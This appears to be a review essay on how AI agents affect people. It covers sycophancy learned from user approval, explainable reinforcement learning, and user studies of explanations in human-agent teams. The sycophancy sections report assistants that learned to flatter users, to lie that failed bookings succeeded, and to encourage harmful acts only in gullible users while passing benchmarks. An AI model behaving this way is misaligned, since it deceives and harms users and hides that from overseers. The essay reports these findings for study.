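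Before the release, the model generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company released the model because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

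The A/B test was a weak check because, like the rivalry score in Chef's Hat, it repeated the training signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If the model had learned to win clicks through flattery, the test would record this as an improvement.

The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no figures, and changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed.

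OpenAI responded by promising to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, still sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of two-choice questions when given no special instructions, where 50% would be neutral.

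### Training on simulated thumbs

Researchers can't easily study the harm from training a model on real users' approval, because those users might be hurt, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the assistant to respond more like its best-rated responses and less like its worst-rated ones, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

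They used about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

| Setting | What won approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
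| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Like the Overcooked agent that left plates near its partner, the assistant learned to influence people without being rewarded for doing so, but the assistant's reward came from the person it was influencing.

Not every user would reward an assistant for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The rest approved of sound advice, and their descriptions hinted that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.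 It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose sound advice wins approval 80% of the time from everyone, while harmful encouragement wins it 95% of the time from gameable users and 10% of the time from others. The average approval is then:

- Sound advice for everyone: 80%
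- Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.7%
- Encouragement for gameable users only: 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 80 = 80.3%

Training favours the last policy because it has the highest average. A developer would see approval rise by 0.3 percentage points and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Standard tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, which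 is harder to notice.

The experiments show that models will learn to find and exploit this kind of feedback in training if some users give it. They don't show how many real users give it, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with advice on harmful acts was unrealistic.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who rate conversations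 may not be typical, and their ratings don't measure whether anyone was harmed, but the result suggests that some approval from real users favours answers of this kind.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants recalled a dispute of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as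 "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed the average ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
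|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

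People still preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Training on thumbs-up ratings collected at that point would have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

People often didn't notice the flattery, and many described the affirming assistant as objective or fair. One reason, according to Stanford (2026), is that AI models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and instead used neutral, academic language. When a user asked about pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

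The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition, which Cheng and colleagues left out because people often took neutral replies as approval. The comparison assistant condemned what people had done, so some of the difference may come from its criticism rather than the other assistant's flattery. In the live chats, nobody could know whether a participant really had been in the wrong, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake.

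Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant, using a second model call to remove any affirming language. In a study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier study came from the criticism, but it doesn't contradict that study's result, which was about willingness to apologise.

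### Effects that appear later

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant in 12 sessions, while a control group used no assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people.

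The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. However, approval, unlike satisfaction, would have favored the sycophantic assistant, because people found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it.

Measuring choices instead of ratings, as in the Coins experiments, may not solve this, because people can want to come back to an assistant that is making their other relationships seem worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

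OpenAI's first account proposed giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people tire of flattery. But in the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, so satisfaction measured at the end could still have favoured it.

### What approval is still good for

Flattery doesn't always win approval. Naveed and Fain assigned people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, with 200 people discussing policy questions and another 198 getting feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In the policy discussions,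 people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

People may have rated the accuracy-first version low because they disliked disagreement, or only because they disliked how it disagreed. The study can't separate the two. If the problem is tone, the ratings are useful feedback, and the developer can make the assistant more polite without making it less accurate. Feeling disrespected is also itself a social effect.

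Another AI model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between the four versions. A developer who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the accuracy-first version was worse at helping people write. The grades, however, did not show that people found that version's manner unpleasant, at least in the policy discussions.

There are other reasons to keep collecting approval. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and on most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models favoured correcting the user. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a self-report measure in the reward covers only what people can notice and are willing to report at that moment. It leaves out whether they apologised to a friend or still thought the advice was good a month later.

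Those outcomes arrive too late to score each response during training. Developers could still measure them before a release by giving volunteers either the old or the new model for a few weeks, then asking about their decisions and relationships as well as their views of the assistant. They would also need to examine small groups of users separately, because an average over all users could hide bad treatment of 2% of them.

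## What explainable reinforcement learning explains, and to whom

Developers can't tell from a score or from users' approval how an agent has learned to treat people, but they could examine how it makes decisions. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) offers many methods for this, which developers can use to answer different questions about the agent.

An invented example from the cooking game Overcooked can show how the main explanation methods work. A narrow passage connects the pots to the serving counter. An agent carrying soup through it meets a person coming the other way with an onion. The agent could step back to let the person through, but it keeps moving forward until the person gives way. It estimates a return of 18 points for moving forward and 16 for stepping back.

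### Four questions about one move

A saliency map shows which inputs mattered. One way to make a map is to hide each part of the screen in turn and record how much the agent's estimates change. If the agent values moving forward at 18, hiding the soup might cut that estimate to 6, while hiding the person might raise it only to 19. The map would then show the soup brightly and the person faintly. Saulières found that most methods for identifying important inputs use saliency maps, which work only for agents that take images as input.

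Reward decomposition shows which part of the reward drove the choice. The developer splits the reward into parts, and the agent learns a separate value for each:

Q(s, a) = Q_serve(s, a) + Q_prepare(s, a)

| Action | Serving soup | Preparing the next soup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Step back | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Moving forward delays the person's onion, which costs the team 1 point, but serving the soup sooner is worth 3.

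Causal and contrastive explanations describe what would have happened otherwise. A user might ask why the agent moved forward instead of stepping back, and learn that stepping back would have delayed the soup by four steps. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the situation that would have changed the action, such as "with no soup in its hands, the agent would have stepped back". *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a contrastive method that traces the most likely course of events and puts it into a sentence template. Another method, by Prashan Madumal and colleagues, answers "why" and "why not" questions with a graph of how actions influence outcomes.

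Behaviour summaries show what the agent typically does, usually in short video clips. The difficulty is choosing the clips. One system, which its developers tried on the video game Pacman, picks the moments where the choice of action matters most to the agent:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the worst option in the passage is worth 15 points, the importance of that moment is 18 − 15 = 3. Near the end of the game, the agent might be one step from the counter with a soup worth 20 points and no time for anything else. The importance of that moment is 20 − 0 = 20, so it is included in the video, while the meeting in the passage probably isn't.

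Sequeira and Gervasio also selected clips by other criteria, such as how often a situation occurred or how certain the agent was of what to do. They trained agents with different goals and perceptual abilities to play a video game, then asked people to judge the agents' strengths and weaknesses from the clips. Clips of only good or only bad moments gave people false expectations. Combining frequent and rare situations gave them a correct general idea of the agent's ability. Selecting by frequency would also include clips of the passage if the agent often met people there.

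### The person in the passage

These methods can all produce correct answers that leave out how the agent's move affected the person, who had to back out and may have found this annoying. The saliency map shows the person only as a faint patch on the screen, and the reward decomposition reflects their presence only through the delay in handling an onion.

Suppose another agent steps back in the passage and makes up the time elsewhere, so that both agents serve six soups. Developers can use behaviour summaries to compare policies, and a good comparison would show that the two agents behave differently in the passage, but not whether people notice or mind the first agent's habit.

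Inspecting a policy alone can't reveal how its actions affect people, because the same move might irritate one person and amuse another. This limitation isn't a flaw in XRL methods, but it means developers can't rely on them to find social effects unless they add information from the people affected.

XRL research also rarely explains interactions that unfold over time. Saulières counted 176 works that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain a single action, but only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. An explanation of how the agent and the person came to be face to face, and who gave way last time, would belong in that small group. Saulières suggests that XRL inherited its priorities from methods for explaining classifiers, which mostly explain either one decision or the whole model.

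An explanation's usefulness also depends on who it is for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) cites an argument that AI researchers usually build explanations from their own perspective, which makes the explanations most useful for debugging. A developer looking for a bug wants to know why the agent moved forward, while the person in the passage might prefer to know whether it will do so again.

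Barros and colleagues cited two XRL papers as examples of neglect, one by Sequeira and Gervasio and the other by Madumal and colleagues. Both papers reported tests with people, but those tests evaluated the explanation methods, not the effects of how an agent plays.

### How many explanations researchers test with people

Only 55 (23%) of the 238 papers that Saulières placed directly within explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) evaluated their method with a user study. Saulières began with the papers covered by 12 earlier surveys, added XRL papers that those papers cited, and searched Google Scholar for terms such as "explainable" and "interpretable". The collection runs to 2024 and includes papers regardless of citation count.

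A much lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They covered explainable AI as a whole, in three steps:

1. With a librarian's help, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI.
2. They narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract also had a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "user interview".
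3. Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested the method with people.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. This is better read as a minimum than as an estimate, because the researchers did not check the other 18,001 papers. Their search phrases included "user" followed by "test", "trial" or "feedback", but not "user study", so the search could miss a paper that used only that common term. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would raise the figure only to 7%.

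Smaller surveys suggest that the true figure is even higher. Suh and colleagues mention one that found user testing in 8 of 25 XRL papers, and another that found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated their methods with users. A third survey found user studies in 16 of 74 XRL papers. Together with Saulières's count, the XRL surveys put the share at between a fifth and a third, so most XRL papers still offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

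The tests also vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that involved people, 13 did not report how many took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### Opinions about explanations

Gyevnar and Towers argue that such questions reveal only people's opinions. In their view, a good explanation should help people do something, so researchers should test what people can do with it. They propose several tasks:

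| Task | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Easy to check | May be easy to guess, and says little about long-term plans |
| Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Has a clear right answer | Developers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict its next sub-goal | Suits long tasks | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
| Say what would have to change for it to act differently | Works in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

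Each test also restricts what an explanation can include. For example, the first test can't be used on an explanation that states the agent's next action, because that gives away the answer.

For agents that work with people, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's results and how often the partners get in each other's way. In their example, a soldier protects a villager from skeletons. If the soldier always stands next to the villager, the villager is safe but may be unable to farm. Counting such conflicts helps show how the agent affects its partner, although Gyevnar and Towers suggest it as a way to judge whether explanations help a team coordinate.

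Self-report is still worth collecting because ratings can indicate whether people are likely to adopt a system, and comparing ratings with test results can show whether people's beliefs about an agent are accurate.

### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of reinforcement learning agents by testing whether users could identify the agents' goals, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

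One hundred people recruited online were each shown a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. They did this four times with each of four kinds of explanation, and said how confident they were in each answer. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" combines "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Helped me understand the goal (1–5) |
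|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were badly overconfident with every method except perhaps the video. With the saliency map, they felt confident about nearly half their answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. With the sentence describing the next action, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right.

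The ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. People rated the sentence almost as helpful as the video, although the sentence left them close to guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. The best method did get the highest rating, but the ratings put the other three in the wrong order.

One goal raised the forecast's second-place score. Participants correctly identified the agent trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, probably because it was the only one that had negative expected rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the neural network relied on different parts of the screen from those people thought mattered for a goal.

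The comparison somewhat favours the video and the forecast. Towers had helped to develop both, and both show what happens over time, which suits a question about long-term goals. A saliency map might do better in a test of what the agent is reacting to. The comparison also lacked a condition without an explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers recommend one. They say that a description of the next action can sometimes stand in for it, and by that standard the saliency map was worse than no explanation.

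Towers and colleagues list other weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, the study had no attention checks, and the agents sometimes played badly. But they also cite two earlier studies in which people answered different questions about agents' rewards and again did poorly while feeling confident.

The results support Gyevnar and Towers on measuring understanding, where there is a right answer and people can be wrong about whether they know it. They don't show that self-report is equally unreliable for feelings such as frustration, which can't be checked against a right answer. Problems arise when researchers use ratings of one as evidence of the other, for instance by treating "I understood the agent" as proof of understanding.

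Overconfidence could also affect an agent's partners directly. In the Coins experiments, people's impressions of an agent's motives predicted whether they would play with it again. An explanation that left people certain of the wrong motive could make them avoid a helpful agent or return to a selfish one.

### Explanations that mention other players

Some researchers have tried to bring other people into the explanation itself. Dazeley and colleagues use a scale of explanation levels, which would apply to the kitchen example roughly as follows:

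| Level | What it explains | Why the agent moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | How the input led to the action | It had soup and the counter was ahead |
| Disposition | The agent's current goal | It was trying to serve the soup |
| Social | What it predicted others would do | It predicted that the person would back out |
| Cultural | What it believed others expected of it | Cooks here expect whoever has soup to go first |

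A further level covers how the agent produced the explanation. Dazeley and colleagues report that most explainable AI research is at the lowest level. They think RL is a good basis for the higher levels because an RL agent has goals and its actions lead to one another. Their Causal XRL Framework, based on a psychological model of how people explain behaviour, is a plan for combining all the levels in one conversation.

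An explanation at the social level would be an improvement for the person in the passage, because it would tell them that the agent had expected them to move. But it would still give only the agent's reasons, and an agent could predict perfectly that someone will back out without representing whether they mind. Many agents also make no such prediction. An agent trained by Q-learning may have learned only that moving forward earns reward, and any statement about what it expected of the person would then be plausible but made up.

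According to Gäde and colleagues, researchers working on the card game Chef's Hat are using explainable AI to let agents communicate how they adapt to other players' strategies. *Moody Learners* (Barros, Tanevska and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method, which converts an agent's Q-values into confidence that it will win, and then into a "mood" with two dimensions, pleasure and arousal. The mood changes gradually, so an observer can follow how well the game is going by the agent's own estimate.

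Each agent also estimates its opponents' moods. It can't see their cards, so it generates 100 possible hands and uses its own Q-values to estimate how good the opponent's move would be with each. Barros and colleagues tested this in 100 games between two agents trained with deep Q-learning and two trained with proximal policy optimisation. The estimated moods correlated strongly with the opponent's own (0.84 to 0.92) when both agents had learned by the same method, but only weakly (0.08 to 0.24) when they had learned by different methods.

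The agents in effect used their own evaluations of the game as a model of everyone else's. This is a poor basis for understanding human opponents, who were not part of the experiment and may evaluate the game differently from any of the agents. The "mood" is also only a summary of expected success, and a person can enjoy a game they are losing or be bored by one they are winning.

In *Mullet's Gambit*, Triglia, Barros and colleagues (2024) compared RL agents for Chef's Hat with agents that follow simple rules. They concluded that the RL agents learn not only to win but also to disrupt opponents by leaving them fewer possible actions. Alamdari and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their considerate agent for keeping other people's options open.

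Explanations of an agent's behavior are more useful if they include how its actions affect the opponent's options, because these are effects on the other player that developers can find in a game log. However, a player with few options isn't necessarily frustrated. Skilled human players also try to restrict their opponents, and some people enjoy being put under pressure. Developers can use the log to decide what to ask players about, but they still need to ask players whether they were frustrated.

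### Do impressions explain a policy?

In their plan for the rivalry experiments, Barros and colleagues wrote that one way to explain an agent's behaviour is to measure its impact on humans. Because their agents differed only in how they played, differences in people's ratings should reflect differences in strategy. Researchers could then use the ratings to describe a strategy in terms anyone can follow, such as whether the agent comes across as a threat or an equal. When the experiments were run, however, the rivalry scores did not distinguish the two types of learning agent.

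People's impressions of an agent can sometimes reveal how it works. In the Coins experiments, participants' warmth ratings accurately reflected a setting in the reward function, but participants also tended to rate the selfish agents as more competent, although those agents had done worse in training. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell which impression was accurate.

Even an accurate impression of an agent doesn't tell a developer which feature of the policy produced it, and a developer needs that from an explanation. People might find an agent frustrating because it blocks passages or because it ignores hints, and these problems need different repairs. Calling the agent frustrating describes the policy's effect on people without explaining what in the policy causes it.

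Researchers could use Gyevnar and Towers's tests to check whether a particular impression of an agent helps people understand its behavior. They could tell some newcomers how earlier players had described the agent, tell others nothing, and ask everyone to predict its next moves or identify its goal. The descriptions would explain something about the policy if they improved people's predictions, and would still be evidence of a social effect if they didn't.

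Labels can also help developers decide what to explain. In the larger Hanabi study, players could press a button when an agent made a questionable move. Developers could use those button presses, instead of gaps between Q-values, to choose the clips for a behaviour summary, which would then show the moves that bother people most. They could then apply the other XRL methods to those moves. In the kitchen example, the person's complaint would lead developers to the passage, and the reward decomposition would show that the agent had made the person back out for a gain of 2 points.

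## Do explanations help human teammates?

If the person in the narrow passage had read a message about where the agent was going, they might have stepped aside sooner or minded less. Most user tests of explanations rely on observers, who have time to study each explanation. A teammate has to read it while cooking, building or driving, so an explanation that observers find clear may not help a teammate.

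### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in the video game Minecraft with a computer-controlled robot. The robot gathered materials, made tools and left spare items in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as small decision trees rather than training it with RL, although RL can produce similar trees.

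The first experiment tested whether explanations helped people understand the robot. Forty-eight people watched it play with no explanation, with a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or with its decision tree on screen and the active branch highlighted. Play stopped every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people answer questions about how the robot made decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next.

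Thirty people built the house, first alone and then three times with the robot, once with each version. They thought they were working with three different robots, but the program was always the same. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast they had built alone.

Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. Half of the participants also saw the robot's guesses about what they were doing, and the experts among them took longer than the other experts.

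The ratings did not follow the building times. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so the researchers combined them:

| Rating | Decision tree compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Working alliance (a sense of working together) | Higher |
| Positive traits as a teammate | Higher |
| Closeness | Higher (also higher with the status phrase) |
| Intelligence | Higher |
| Trust | Higher only among people who did not see the robot's guesses |
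| Fluency, robot's contribution, likeability, workload | No significant difference |

People rated the same robot as more intelligent when they could see its tree. Experts' opinion of it also improved, even though the explanations slowed them down. A developer who relied on these ratings would have shown the tree to everyone, including the experts.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers defined the two groups after seeing how the building times clustered. They also tested ten rating scales, so a weaker difference, such as the one in trust, could be due to chance.

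### Explaining the plan in advance

People who get the explanation before the task don't have to read during it. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this with 43 people, after excluding six because of technical errors. In an on-screen maze, a person and a robot each had to collect a jewel from behind a door that opened only while the other stood on a button. They could do this in several orders.

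Before the first game, some participants saw the robot's plan as captioned pictures of the key moments. Others saw it as a video that paused at those moments, as an ordinary video, or not at all. Those who saw the pictures or the paused video finished the first game significantly faster than those who saw nothing. The groups' ratings of how fluent the teamwork felt did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

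In a second task, the person and two robots had to cross paths without colliding. All three kinds of explanation shortened the first game, and this time they also made the teamwork feel more fluent. The difference may be that the robots in this task kept to their own plan, so people who didn't know it had more reason to be annoyed. The maze robot worked out the person's plan and adapted to it, with or without an explanation.

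The explanations did not prepare people for a new partner. After several games, participants played with a robot that used a random plan and didn't explain it. Those who had seen explanations earlier were no faster than the rest. Everyone had practised by then, so there may have been little room to improve. The groups without explanations were also small, with eight people in the maze and seven in the crossing task.

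### An agent that announces its next job

The agent in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* was trained with RL. One part of its policy chose among 12 jobs in the Overcooked kitchen, such as fetching an onion, and another part chose the moves. The explanations described the agent's current job in words. They appeared at moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and at most once every six seconds.

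Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second games with a silent agent, one that displayed text, or one that spoke:

| | Silent (14 people) | Text (14) | Speech (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Explanations had no significant effect on the score (p = 0.136), and the three groups did not differ significantly in how fast they improved (p = 0.151). The paper suggests that explanations may still help people adapt to the agent, because the two groups that received them, taken together, improved faster than the silent group (p = 0.087). But those two groups also seem to have started lower. If each group improved steadily, scores rose from about 100 to 128 with explanations and from about 118 to 132 without. The explanations may have made the first game harder,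 which left people more room to improve.

The study doesn't show whether explanations help or hurt performance. It was likely to detect only differences of about 18 points or more, which is almost the value of one soup. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4. Large gains therefore look unlikely for players like these, who were mostly experienced gamers, but a small gain or a substantial loss is still possible.

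The effect on the bond is much clearer. People felt less of a bond with the speaking agent than with either of the others, and the overall difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. The paper's explanation is that speech leads people to expect the agent to keep its word, but the agent chooses its job again at every time step and may drop the one it has just announced. Text announcements had the same problem, but several people didn't notice them until later games.

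The Minecraft robot, by contrast, finished each action before choosing the next, so its status phrase stayed true for longer. This may be partly why explanations strengthened the working alliance with that robot. The voice may also have contributed to the weaker bond, because each participant's browser generated the speech and the quality varied.

### Showing moves and showing rules

Developers can also explain an agent whose policy nobody can read. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on recorded games of Overcooked to predict an agent's next three actions. They displayed the predictions as arrows and icons on the floor of the game's kitchen. Eighty-seven people played in five kitchens with two RL agents. One group saw the predictions, another saw random ones, and a third saw none.

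The real predictions raised the team's reward in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, the players could easily divide the work without crossing paths, so there was little to predict. Random predictions didn't help, so the benefit came from the information rather than from having something extra on the screen. People who saw the real predictions also felt better able to anticipate the agent, but they were not significantly more satisfied with it as a teammate, since its behaviour hadn't changed.

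Showing people an agent's rules was less useful. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used RL to train decision-tree policies for two Overcooked kitchens and tested them with 50 people in five groups. Two groups played with the same fixed tree, but only one could look at it between games. Their scores did not differ significantly. The researchers had simplified the trees to only two or three endpoints, so there may not have been much to learn from them.

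A third group could edit the tree between games. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored higher than either group with the fixed tree. The rules seem to have been useful when people could change them, although some found the editor hard to use.

A neural network that people could not read got the best results, scoring significantly higher than every version of the tree in the kitchen where players had to cooperate. It started with an advantage because it had done better than the trees in training. Yet people's ratings of the network and the editable tree did not differ significantly, which suggests that being able to change an agent may make up for some of its weaknesses.

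### What an explanation costs

An explanation can correct a person's beliefs about the agent, but it takes attention away from the task. Suppose that 30 status phrases appear during a build, and each takes a second to read (all numbers here are invented). Three of them tell the person that the robot is already fetching something they were about to fetch, which saves 20 seconds each time. The phrases save 60 seconds and take 30 seconds to read. If the person instead has to read a decision tree for three seconds each time, reading takes 90 seconds and the explanations slow them down.

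An expert might have guessed two of the three cases anyway. The phrases would then save only 20 seconds but still take 30 to read. Reading them may also interrupt a good routine, for example by prompting the expert to reconsider a plan that already fitted what the robot was doing.

The attention account fits the Minecraft results, including the experts' slower times when they had more to read. However, neither the Minecraft study nor the 2026 Overcooked study found a significant difference in reported workload. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from building times.

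Timing and placement also affect how much attention an explanation takes. Players are already looking at the kitchen floor, so they can easily take in arrows there, but they can easily miss text at the bottom of the screen. An explanation before the game doesn't interrupt play, but it can't cover later changes of plan.

### When a person can take over

Some people supervise an agent instead of working beside it, like a driver who can take the wheel of a self-driving car. They need to know where the agent performs badly. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, model this as a decision in which taking over has a cost *c* and puts the person in control for a fixed number of steps. It is worth taking over if

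V_human − c > V_agent

where V_human is the expected return if the person takes over now, and V_agent is the expected return if the agent carries on.

Suppose V_human is 14 and *c* is 3, so taking over is worth 14 − 3 = 11. If V_agent is 9 in the left lane and 13 in the other lanes, the person should take over only in the left lane. An explanation that makes the agent seem 3 points better in every lane would stop the person from taking over in the left lane. One that makes it seem 3 points worse in every lane would make the person take over needlessly in the others. Raising or lowering trust equally in all lanes doesn't help, because the person needs to trust the agent only in some of them.

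Menkes and colleagues built a simulated car with this kind of weakness. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. Participants watched five clips of its driving, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Some saw clips chosen because a computer model could learn the car's policy from them, and others saw clips that scored worse on this test. People who saw the better clips made better choices (160 participants, p = 0.02).

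The test left out much of what makes real takeovers difficult, because participants saw paused scenes and had to choose one from each pair. It showed that good clips are better than poor ones, but it had no group without clips, so it can't show whether clips are better than nothing. An earlier pilot found that people who saw a crash in the clips tended to link the agent with other crash scenes, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. A dramatic clip could therefore lead people to take over in the wrong places.

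### More trust without better judgement

Explanations can increase trust whether or not the agent deserves it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), by Webb, Huang and colleagues, 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when the robot did. That is good if the robot had a sound reason, but a poor excuse might have restored trust just as well.

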